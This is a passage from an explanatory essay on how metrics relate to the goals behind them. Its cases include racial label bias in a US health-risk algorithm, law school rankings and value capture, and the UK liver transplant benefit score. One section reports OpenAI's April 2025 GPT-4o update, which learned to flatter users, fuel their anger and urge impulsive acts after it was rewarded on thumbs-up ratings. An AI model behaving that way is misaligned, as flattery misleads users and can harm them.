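| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** | 26.7% |

All three programs were fairly good at finding patients who would do badly on any of these outcomes, but the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. An evaluator who checked only overall accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

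When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, its staff repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84 percent. New York's regulators told Optum, which made the program, to stop using it or produce evidence against the study. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, replied that the model was highly predictive of cost.

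Later research suggests that the problem is common and that more data can make it worse. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined eight important uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their futures. In all eight, they found at least partial evidence of a mismatch between what the software predicted and what its users cared about. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) returned to the health-cost case, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained one program to predict costs from everything known about each patient and another to predict them from current health alone. The program with less information found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and selected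 more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects who has good access to care.

Researchers have also built checks for this kind of error. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has evaluators check whether the outcome a program predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a method for spotting a biased label using a sample of about a thousand patients.

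### The regress of standards

UnitedHealth's reply is close to what a defender of the constitutive view would say. The program was accurate about its own target, and its critics faulted it only by switching to another measure, the number of chronic conditions. They chose that measure too, and Obermeyer and colleagues admit there is "no single, precise way to measure" health. To show counting conditions was the right standard, they would need another standard, which somebody would also have to choose, and so on without end.

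The experiment gives this reply some support. Each program did best on the outcome it had learned to predict, so an analyst who judged each program by its own label would have no reason to prefer one over another.

But the program's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs. Accurate cost predictions serve that purpose only if patients with greater needs also have higher costs. The critics could therefore judge the program against the goal its users already had.

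The critics also had more than one measure of illness. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Each measure has flaws: a count of conditions depends on what doctors write down, for example, and a high blood pressure reading may only mean that the patient was nervous. But because the flaws are different, it would be a strange coincidence if all the measures made Black patients look sicker when they were not. This argument doesn't require a perfect measure, just as Regnault didn't need to know the true temperature to find fault with mercury thermometers.

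The measures could still share a flaw, because they all came from one hospital's records. A patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on file, however ill she is. But Black patients seem to have received less care, so missing diagnoses would probably have hidden some of their illness. The real gap may have been larger than the one the researchers found.

The regress argument would also apply to all empirical knowledge, because all of it depends on standards that people could question further. Even using a payslip as evidence of someone's wage depends on such a standard. This is a reason to keep checking standards, but it doesn't make them all equally good.

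*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues instead that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity, and that the fault was that cost is not an *ethically* adequate stand-in for need when people have unequal access to care. Cost might well pass as a measure of how much care people use, but as a measure of need it failed an ordinary comparison with other evidence of illness, the sort of test that Jacobs and Wallach recommend. Finding this error did not require settling an ethical question, although ethics explains why the error mattered so much.

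### Errors that more measurement cannot expose

Suppose a hospital openly ran its programme to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that reducing costs was part of the purpose, and that predicting costs was reasonable to that extent. They could still tell such a hospital that it ought to predict avoidable costs, since a programme can't save money on unavoidable ones. But if they thought the hospital should care more about illness than about savings, blood tests couldn't show that they were right, because the agreement between measures of illness shows that cost is a poor measure of need, not that need should be the target.

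Need may not be the whole target either. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care, which may be false of someone who is too ill for it to help. Researchers could test this factual assumption by offering places at random and comparing the results. They would not learn from such a trial whether a place should go to the patient who would gain most or to the one who is worst off.

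The evidence rules out total costs as a label but also leaves more than one alternative, as the completion view would predict. Selecting patients by avoidable costs or by chronic conditions identifies more sick patients than selecting by total costs, and both methods select more Black patients. To choose between them, somebody has to decide how bad different illnesses are. A simple count treats arthritis and heart failure as equally serious, which few doctors would accept, but no medical test can determine how many cases of arthritis are as bad as one of heart failure.

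People can abuse the freedom to replace a standard. When a computer passes a test of intelligence, such as playing chess well, sceptics often answer that the test did not capture what they meant by intelligence, and their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth defends the sceptics because he thinks such tests are proxies, and that people should update a proxy once they see how it falls short. Replacing the test is reasonable if the sceptics can name an ability that it missed and that they would have thought important beforehand. If they can't, no result could ever count against them, and their new test does not correct the old one.

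In some fields, nobody can observe the target. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show only who was arrested, and police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol most. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined nearly 26,000 felony cases from one large American county and asked whether a program that predicts arrests should use the location of each arrest. Including it can improve predictions of arrests but worsen predictions of crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the lightly policed area may have committed more offences.

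Because the researchers had no record of actual offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The program did better without the location when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and better with it when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A court that uses arrests as a proxy can therefore be confident that its metric is inaccurate but unable to tell from its own records which of the two programs is closer to the truth.

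## Does using a metric change what people aim at?

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a metric when people aim at it. Using a metric may also change people's goals. A court that reports every year how well it predicts arrests might gradually stop asking who commits crimes, and then nobody there would object that arrests are a poor proxy for crime.

Critics of metrics often conflate the constitutive view, that a metric defines the target from the start, with the claim that people who use a metric for long enough come to want a high score for its own sake.

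Observation can't settle the first claim. Even if the residents of the clinic road had wanted something definite beforehand, a defender of the claim could say that their wishes did not yet amount to a target. The second claim is about cause and effect, so researchers can test it by finding out what people wanted before they had the metric, what they want now, and whether the metric explains the difference.

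### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative's long European holiday with two old friends. She was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goal. Nguyen guesses that the friends never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

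He calls this value capture and defines it by three conditions. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their environment, often an institution, gives them an explicit and usually simplified version of some value, such as a score. Third, this version comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, and they don't adapt it to themselves.

The last condition excludes many ordinary uses of metrics. Suppose a woman wants to feel better in her body and aims for a daily number of steps. If she checks after a few months whether she does feel better, and would give up the step counter if she didn't, she is using the steps as a proxy and is still in control. The same is true of a future immigration lawyer who looks for a highly ranked law school because she will need influence, as long as she would trade some rank for a school that taught her more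 about activism.

Nguyen counts as value capture both cases in which a metric replaces values a person already had and cases in which a person who hasn't worked out her values adopts the metric to avoid doing so. He also includes people who would describe their values exactly as before. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her articles by how often other people cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture and suspects that it is just as common. If he is right, value capture is hard to study, because a questionnaire about the academic's values would show no change.

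### Why simple scores win

Nguyen argues that metrics change people's aims partly through their private reasoning. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to believe things that are easy to take in, such as a claim printed in a more legible font. Numbers are familiar to everyone, so an applicant may trust a ranking over her own vague sense that a school would suit her. Aiming only for a higher score, such as a step count, is also a relief because it avoids the problems of most goals in life, which are hard to explain, conflict with one another, and often leave us unsure whether we have achieved them.

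The rest of the explanation is that metrics make choices easier to justify to other people. An applicant who chose a school for its atmosphere may struggle to explain that to her parents, but she can tell anyone that it ranked fifth. Institutions need reasons that outsiders can understand even more than individuals do. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, with one hide being as much land as an average family needed to live on. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people who knew the area could say how big it should be. A distant official can administer acres much more easily, but the number of acres doesn't show whether a family can live on them.

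The experiments on legibility are about what people believe, so they don't show that people come to *want* whatever is easiest to count. The Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, is a better example for Nguyen's purpose. The UN published it with a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and came to care a great deal about improving their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. Ministers may still have wanted the prestige.

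### Games and the cost of a borrowed goal

Taking on a simple goal isn't harmful in itself, and people do it for fun whenever they play a game. A chess player can want nothing but checkmate for an hour, and enjoy knowing exactly how well she is doing because the rules define what counts as winning. Nguyen calls games a "momentary refuge" from the complexity of ordinary values. The chess player stops caring about checkmate when the game ends, but the friends with the Fitbits had no set point at which to stop.

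Nguyen returned to this contrast in his 2026 book *The Score*, where he asks why scoring systems bring so much joy in games but make official rankings lifeless. According to the University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen's New Book 'The Score' Shines Light* (2026), the book adds that institutions limit what they record, and that software that learns from their records is likely to have the same limits. For example, a program that helps a university raise its graduation rate does not measure whether students have become more curious.

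In the 2024 paper, Nguyen argues that value capture does harm by making people's goals fit them less well. He relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people find out which goals suit them by trying them. Interest and absorption are some evidence that a goal suits them, and boredom is evidence that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs instead, and came home from trips feeling restored. Someone who thinks advancing up the scale is the whole point of climbing will not make that adjustment. She can't redesign the metric to suit herself either, since its makers need it to be the same for everybody.

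On this account, consent doesn't remove the harm, because people can freely choose a goal that fits them badly. In an earlier version of the paper, Nguyen attributed the harm to a loss of autonomy. He dropped that argument in response to feminist philosophers' criticisms of idealized conceptions of autonomy, though he thinks a more refined version might work.

The argument from fit has limits that Nguyen mostly accepts. Some climbers flourish by working their way up the scale. When very large numbers of people have to act together, as in cutting carbon emissions, he thinks a precise shared target can be worth the loss of fit.

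### American law schools

Nguyen's main evidence comes from the *U.S. News & World Report* law school rankings, which began in the 1980s. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder started studying the rankings' effects in 2003 and had conducted about 170 interviews by 2013, according to a University of Iowa article from that year. They also read online discussions among law school applicants. Their book, *Engines of Anxiety*, came out in 2016.

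As Nguyen summarizes Sauder and Espeland's findings, law schools used to have different missions. Some concentrated on research or on preparing students for corporate work, and others on serving poor communities nearby. Applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Once the rankings became influential, a school whose mission the formula ignored fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. Most schools abandoned their original missions and reorganized admissions and teaching around the formula, which gave the most weight to new students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment. The ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports that Sauder and Espeland, drawing on interviews with 137 administrators and faculty members, found that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank and many were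 spending heavily in a kind of arms race.

Nguyen points out that none of this shows that the deans' values had changed. A dean who will lose donors if her school slips has a good reason to chase a ranking she despises. Nguyen thinks the students are a clearer case. Employers care about rankings too, so some applicants were only responding to incentives, but Espeland and Sauder concluded that a majority cared about rank directly. These applicants assumed that they should get into the best school they could, and that the best school was the one ranked highest.

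This is good evidence that the rankings changed how people behaved, but weaker evidence that they changed what people wanted. The research began long after the rankings were introduced, so it could not compare the same applicants before and after. People who discuss admissions online may also care more about rank than other applicants do. A better test would offer applicants two schools with the same fees, teaching and job prospects. An applicant who still insisted on the higher-ranked school, without expecting it to impress anyone, would be treating rank as a goal in itself.

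The timing suggests that whatever changed in the schools took years. Sauder told the University of Iowa that schools didn't really take the rankings seriously until the mid-1990s, so publishing a ranking did not immediately give them a new target.

### Since the boycott

In November 2022, Yale's law school, which had held first place every year since 1990, announced it was withdrawing from the *U.S. News* rankings. Harvard followed. Its dean, John Manning, wrote that the criteria worked against schools' efforts to admit students from a wider range of economic backgrounds, give financial aid based on need, and support graduates who wanted public interest careers (The Washington Times, 2022). More than 60 schools eventually stopped supplying data. *U.S. News* responded by changing its method so that it could keep ranking them without their cooperation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stanford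 Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time*.

After three decades of rankings, some deans could still name aims that the formula left out, which suggests that value capture among the schools was incomplete. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a dean can sincerely describe her school's mission and still base her decisions on the ranking, like the academic who counts citations. Protest may also have been easier for famous schools. Some lower-ranked ones were reluctant to withdraw, according to the headline of the ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings*.

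Employment and bar passage (the share of graduates who pass the exam to practise law) now make up 58 percent of the score. In the April 2026 ranking, Stanford took sole first place and Yale fell to a tie for second, which Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Dethrones Yale as Top Law School* (2026) attributes to these two measures. Someone whose only goal was to attend the highest-ranked school would have had to choose a different school, although the schools themselves might have changed little since the year before.

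Academics' opinions of law schools do not simply follow the current ranking formula. TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026) shows that Berkeley, which joined the boycott, tied for fifth in reputation among academics but came 16th overall. Washington University was 18th in reputation and 13th overall. Academics' opinions could still partly reflect an older formula. The top dozen or so schools hardly changed for many years, and a reputation that an earlier ranking helped to create may outlast that ranking.

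The rankings still matter to the schools. The columnist David Lat thinks that losing even one place can affect a law school's brand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings* (2026). *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes* (Moody, 2026) describes a wave of press releases in which American colleges, including some that had slipped, celebrated this year's *U.S. News* rankings. A press release shows what a college expects its readers to care about, which fits Nguyen's point about public justification, but it is poor evidence of what the college's leaders privately want.

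### A chatbot that flattered its users

With an AI system, engineers can change the objective directly. In training, they reward a chatbot's responses according to several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

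OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI did not measure how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

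The episode shows that changing training rewards can quickly change a system's behaviour in ways its designers did not intend, but not that anybody's values changed. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a response at the time, but she may have disliked flattery as much afterwards as before. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

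OpenAI's own staff came closer to the value capture that Nguyen describes. Before the release, the new version did well on the standard tests and a small trial suggested that users liked it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it because of the positive results, giving a proxy more weight than the judgment of people who had spent time with the model. But OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged flattery, and within days the staff decided that the update did not meet their expectations. This was not value capture, because the staff had used a proxy badly and then corrected the mistake by their earlier standard.

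OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials went well, and take hands-on testing more seriously. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it used feedback. OpenAI made these commitments in 2025 and has since released newer models, so they are not evidence of how ChatGPT behaves now.

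### Scientific concepts and the values they promote

Scientists may influence what people value even without using a metric. *Science and values* (Ratti and Russo, 2024) examines how science affects values, whereas philosophers usually study how values affect science. Ratti and Russo write that concepts and methods "promote" values rather than "cause" them, because other things also affect whether people come to hold a value.

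Ratti and Russo give the economic concept of labour as one example. For a long time, mainstream economists did not count housewives' work as proper labour. Ratti and Russo argue that this concept supported values that perpetuate discrimination against women, whatever the economists intended. They make a similar argument about obesity. If researchers recognize only biochemical causes, doctors and governments will concentrate on those. If researchers also recognize social and economic causes, governments have a reason to regulate the food industry. Ratti and Russo conclude that a scientific concept can end up defining the target of a policy.

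The obesity example combines the two kinds of influence. If a government sets out to tackle the causes of obesity and adopts a purely biochemical account of them, its programme excludes poverty by definition. Whether the public later comes to see obesity as each person's own responsibility is a causal question, and answering it would require surveying people's attitudes over time. Ratti and Russo reconstruct cases and do not measure attitudes, so their argument is more convincing about the first kind of influence than the second.

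Ratti and Russo also discuss programs that predict reoffending, such as COMPAS. Some people think the purpose of punishment is to give offenders what they deserve, and others think it is to protect the public from future crimes. Predictions help only with protection. Ratti and Russo therefore argue that using these programs in sentencing reinforces the second view, even if the data are free of bias. People begin to ask whether the software predicts crimes better than judges do, and forget to ask whether it is better at working out what an offender deserves.

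This is a plausible account of how a tool can narrow a debate, but the effect isn't inevitable. A judge could first decide the longest sentence a crime deserves, then use the prediction only to decide whether a shorter one would be safe. Ratti and Russo accept that judges can also ignore the software, which is one reason they claim only that it promotes a view of punishment.

### When nobody remembers the earlier target

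The rankings can have distorted the schools' aims only if the schools had other aims before. This seems to support the measurement view, or at least the completion view, as does the reward for dead rats in Hanoi. The friends on holiday presumably cared about dinner and the opera before they cared about steps.

A defender of the constitutive view can reply that this works only while somebody still holds the earlier aim. If the last dean who cared about serving poor communities retires, and her successors sincerely want only a high rank, then rank becomes the schools' target and the ranking measures it perfectly.

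That is true of the successors, but it does not show that choosing the metric created the target. The schools started with a different target and lost it over many years. Also, a high rank is not a good target just because people want it.

On the other hand, the fact that people once had an aim is not much of a reason to return to it, because people often improve their aims. The researchers who came to see divorce as a possible opportunity for growth had abandoned an earlier view, but that need not be a distortion, since they could point to something they had learned about how divorced people fare. The new deans would need a comparable reason for thinking that poor communities matter less than their predecessors believed. If they can say only that the old mission lowered the school's ranking, they have explained the change without justifying it. This test works even if nobody still holds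 the old aim, as long as there is some record of it.

A student who adopted the ranking before she had any other idea of a good legal education is a harder case, because she has no earlier target to recover. Nguyen would look for evidence in how her life goes. If she is bored and listless at the school she worked to enter, she has a reason to doubt her goal, whether or not she ever had another. But he concedes that people can be wholehearted and energetic after value capture, like a businessman who cares only about money. If the student is happy, her own experience gives her no reason to complain. She might still have been happier elsewhere. Comparing her with similar students who chose differently could give some evidence of that, but would not show which life was better for her in particular.

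Value capture seldom extends to everyone a metric affects. Suppose the health authority has reported total distance for thirty years and its staff now care only about that number. The household at kilometre 10 still has to travel 9 kilometres to see a doctor, and it can object to that without knowing what the authority originally wanted. People in the communities that law schools stopped serving can object in the same way, because their need for lawyers never depended on the rankings.

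## A worked case: ranking patients for donated livers in the United Kingdom

A patient with a failing liver needs a transplant regardless of any score, but there are more patients than donated livers, so somebody has to rank them. Since March 2018 the United Kingdom has done this through the National Liver Offering Scheme, run by a public body called NHS Blood and Transplant. When a donor dies of a brain injury, a computer program scores every compatible adult on the national waiting list, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

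The British Liver Trust, a charity, says the scheme covers about half of all livers from dead donors. The rest come from people who died after their hearts stopped, and doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose who gets those. Children and people whose livers have suddenly failed have separate, faster lists. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need.

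Doctors, statisticians and patients have since argued about the score's predictions, what it leaves out and what it is for. Each of the four views of metrics explains some of these arguments better than others.

### The Transplant Benefit Score

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) defines the score as the difference between two estimates:

Transplant Benefit Score = M2 − M1

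M2 is the patient's expected survival over the next five years if she receives this liver. M1 is her expected survival over the same five years if she stays on the list. Both are averages over possible outcomes, so a patient with an even chance of dying at once or living through all five years has an expected survival of two and a half years. The program measures survival in days, so a patient who could expect 1,500 days with the transplant and 500 without it would score 1,000.

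*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. A patient's score therefore differs from one liver to the next.

The British Liver Trust's explanation of this metric for patients mixes up two different measures. It says that benefit means extra days of life, but also that the program compares patients' chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. Suppose two patients would certainly live for five years with a transplant, but without one the first would die next month and the second in four years. A transplant improves each patient's chance of being alive in five years by the same amount, but the first patient gains almost five years of life and the second gains one.

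### Need, utility and benefit

The NHS considered three goals for the scheme. If doctors rank by need, the patient likely to die soonest without a transplant goes first. If they rank by utility, the liver goes to the patient who would live longest after receiving it. If they rank by benefit, it goes to the patient whose life it would extend the most. The British Liver Trust calls all three goals important but says they can't all count equally because "they would each pick a different person".

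The table shows how this happens with three invented patients. It lists each patient's expected years of life over the next five years. The last column gives the total for all three if the patient in that row receives the only liver.

| Patient | Without transplant | With transplant | Gain | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.5** | 3.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 2.0 | **4.8** | 2.8 | 6.3 |
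| C | 1.0 | 4.0 | **3.0** | **6.5** |

A has the greatest need, B would live longest with the liver, and C would gain the most from it. But A would live the shortest time with it, B can wait longer than the others, and if C gets it first, A will probably die within months.

Most countries rank by need, which is easy to explain and relatively easy to predict. Ranking by utility requires predicting life after the operation, which is harder, and ranking by benefit requires both predictions. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which favours using benefit scores, says that specialists still have to agree whether benefit should count at all. That disagreement is about the goal, so doctors could know every number in the table and still disagree about whether to save A.

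### How the working group chose benefit

In November 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group to compare ways of offering livers. According to the organisation's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group was told to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later the group recommended allocation by benefit "as the optimum".

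Allen and colleagues describe the test behind this choice. They used national records to build one model of survival on the list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated which patients in a separate group would have received each liver under the three rules. They compared the number of deaths on the list and the patients' total years of life across the simulations and with what had happened. By these criteria, they identified the benefit score as the "optimal" model.

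The neutral-instrument view explains this stage well. Officials set the ends before the statisticians compared the means, and it was clear what standard "optimal" referred to. But the ends largely determined the answer. Without a transplant, the three invented patients would live a combined 3.5 years, and each total in the last column is 3.5 plus the gain of the patient who gets the liver. With only one liver to give, giving it to the patient with the largest gain must therefore produce the largest total.

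The officials could have measured survival from the operation instead. Then only the recipient's years would count, and the same kind of calculation would favour utility. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes that the United Kingdom judges its scheme mainly by survival from registration, although it publishes both figures. Starting at registration seems fairer to patients who die waiting, since their deaths would otherwise be left out of the results, but a simulation can't determine whether counting them is fair.

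The simulation was still necessary, because patients get sicker while they wait and new livers keep arriving. Giving each liver to whoever gains most from it today can waste opportunities tomorrow. Suppose a liver of blood group O arrives today and one of group AB will arrive next week. P, whose blood group is AB, would gain 3 years from either liver. Q, whose group is O, would gain 2.5 years from the first but can't accept the second. If P gets today's liver because she gains more, next week's is no use to Q, and the total gain is 3 years. If Q gets today's liver and P waits a week, the total is 5.5. (The British policy offers group O livers to group O patients first, which prevents this particular loss.)

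*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) calls rules of this kind "myopic", compares one with the British liver score, and develops an alternative for hearts that accounts for future patients and donors. A critic who makes this objection accepts that the scheme should maximize years of life, but argues that ranking patients by immediate benefit is an imperfect proxy for that goal.

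In early results, Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the list fell significantly after the scheme began and that survival from the date of listing improved, while patients did no worse after their operations. However, the scheme replaced regional offering with national offering as well as introducing the score, so a comparison of before and after can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

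The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10 to 11 percent in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 percent since, a period that includes the pandemic. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

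### Patients with liver cancer

Soon after the scheme began, the doctors monitoring it noticed that patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, were getting few offers. NHS Blood and Transplant formed another working group to find out whether updating the models would help.

Part of the problem was prediction. To estimate survival on the list, the statisticians start with a curve for a typical patient and adjust it for each person's age, blood tests and so on. If the curve for cancer patients is too high, the program will overestimate how long all of them can wait and underestimate what they would gain from a transplant. The curve's height depended heavily on which year's patients the statisticians treated as typical. The original models used 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those with cancer, and treated everyone who joined the list after 2012 as if they had joined in those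 years.

The statisticians also had very little evidence about long waits, because most patients receive a transplant, die or leave the list for another reason within two years. Under the old system, doctors usually gave transplants to the sickest patients, so the records rarely showed how soon those patients would have died without one. Ignoring this would make waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians tried to correct for it by adjusting each patient's weight in the analysis, which left wide margins of error.

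The measurement view fits this part of the dispute. How long a cancer patient would live without a transplant doesn't depend on which year a statistician picks as typical. If changing the year greatly changes the estimate, something is wrong with the method. Nobody can check the estimate for an individual patient, who either has the transplant or doesn't, but researchers can test predictions for groups.

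But the working group considered more than accuracy when it chose new models. In a companion paper, NHS Blood and Transplant reports 14 simulations based on 1,194 registrations and 559 donors from 2018–19. The table shows four of them. The second column gives the number of patients who died or left the list because they had become too ill, and the third shows how often a cancer patient ranked first for a liver. Cancer patients made up 21 percent of the list.

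| Simulation | Deaths and removals | Cancer patients ranked first | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (existing scheme) | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| 4 | 51 | 3% | **4,131** |
| 10 | **42** | 23% | 3,725 |
| 14 (recommended) | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

Of all 14 versions, simulation 4 produced the most years of life and simulation 10 the fewest deaths. The group rejected both, although these were the two criteria that had made benefit "optimal". It ruled out simulation 4, along with the existing scheme, because cancer patients ranked first for fewer than 10 percent of livers. In simulation 10, they ranked first for a larger share of livers than their share of the waiting list, so the group ruled that out too. The version it recommended produced about 5 percent fewer patient-years than the existing scheme.

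The group may have distrusted the estimates. The patient-years came from one of the models under review, and the group thought the curves based on real data didn't match what doctors saw in practice. If the group did distrust the estimates, it was using the share of cancer patients as a rough check on their accuracy.

But the paper also describes the change as "more equitable access", and accuracy doesn't explain why cancer patients' share of offers should be close to their share of the list. If they typically gained less from a transplant, a perfectly accurate benefit score would give them fewer livers. The more natural explanation is that the group wanted to give cancer patients a fair chance as well as save years of life. Allen and colleagues list equity of access among the scheme's original aims, though they selected the score using only deaths and years of life.

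The completion view explains this best. The aim of equity existed before the new models and was definite enough for the group to reject a share of 5 percent. But it did not determine a minimum of 10 percent, or show that 23 percent was too many when 21 percent would have been acceptable, so the group had to decide those limits.

Helping one group also affected others. In the recommended simulation, people in their sixties received 43 percent of the transplants, compared with 37 percent in reality, largely because cancer patients tend to be older. Patients with autoimmune or unexplained liver disease received 38 transplants instead of 57. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, although this had been a statistically significant predictor.

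### Older and younger patients

Patient groups also complained about how the score treats older and younger people. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organizations, cites a 2024 study in which Attia and colleagues applied the score to data based on the records of 1,808 patients at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 by the standard measures of disease severity, but their median benefit score was nearly twice as high, at 1,317 days compared with 706.

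Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to receive an offer before they were ill enough to meet the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first. Attia and colleagues also report that the allocation of livers had shifted from younger to older patients since the scheme began.

The two halves of the score show where the gap came from:

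| Median expected survival over five years | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| With a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |

Predicted survival for the two age groups differed by only 26 days with a transplant, but by almost 600 days without one. So the older patients scored higher almost entirely because the model predicted they would die much sooner on the waiting list.

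Whether they really would is a factual question. Attia and colleagues suspect that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data distort the predictions, and a gap this large between equally sick people looks suspicious. But they also note that death rates became more equal across ages after the scheme began, which could mean that the old system had underestimated the danger to older patients. To the extent that the model is wrong, this is a prediction error that better data could correct.

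The five-year limit would also be a problem even if every prediction were perfect. Both age groups were already close to the maximum of 1,826 days after a transplant, and decades of further life for the younger patients would have added nothing to their scores. Someone who could survive two years without a transplant can gain at most three years from one, however long she would live with it.

Suppose that B, from the earlier table, would live 30 years with the transplant and C would live 14, and that neither could live beyond five years without it. Over a whole lifetime, B gains 28 years and C gains 13, so ranking by benefit now puts B first. Extending the five-year window by two years can be enough to do the same. Suppose that 95 percent of patients like B and 75 percent of patients like C are alive five years after the operation, and that none of the survivors die in the next two years.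 If the program counted six years instead of five, B and C would tie at a gain of 3.75 years. If it counted seven, B would gain 4.7 years and C would gain 4.5.

PSC Support and the other organizations explain that the scheme used five years because longer-term data were lacking when it began. They say this underestimates the benefit to younger people, and ask for more weight on survival beyond five years. On this account, gain over five years was a proxy for gain over a lifetime, and it left out much of that gain. Their account fits the original instructions, which called for the longest survival from registration and did not mention a limit. The measurement view can therefore explain why the limit looks like a flaw in the score and not just a rule that some patients dislike.

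But longer records would not settle how to replace the five-year limit. Imagine a 65-year-old man who will die within weeks without a transplant and would live 12 years with one. If every year counts equally, B goes ahead of him, although she can survive for two years without the liver. Many people who are happy to rank patients by benefit over five years would object to that, perhaps because they think the first few years matter more than the twentieth, or because they don't want age to decide who lives. Someone could defend a limit for these reasons even with perfect data, and would then be disagreeing with the patient groups about the goal. The instruction to maximize survival favours counting more than five years, but it wasn't written with this choice in mind and doesn't settle who is right.

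### Lives that the score does not measure

The score measures expected survival but not quality of life. People who responded with PSC Support described waiting for years, unable to work, and one had made plans to end their life. Another itched so constantly that they could hardly sleep. Patients like these may be in no immediate danger of dying, so the expected gain in survival can be small even if a transplant would greatly improve their lives. The patient organizations asked for quality of life to count, but acknowledged that it is hard to compare across diseases.

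This omission makes the score an unfaithful proxy if the target is to help patients, but not if the target is only to save years of life. The scheme has a separate route for "variant syndromes", conditions that justify a transplant although the usual measures of severity don't capture them. The patient with the itching was on this route. The program assigns about 10 percent of the livers in this part of the scheme to the route at random, and ranks the patients on it mainly by how long they have waited. The designers would have had little reason to do this if they had cared only about years of life. They evidently thought that suffering mattered too, but they set aside some livers for these patients instead of deciding how much suffering should count in the score.

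NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme, and in March 2025 the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. The consultation covered the scheme's overall goals as well as how it was working. The organizers presented draft recommendations that September. In its reply, PSC Support says the review recommended a needs-based score that would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond the existing severity measure. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted factor, patients with certain diagnoses would get standard extra points, and individuals could appeal against their priority. The scheme's objectives would also be refined.

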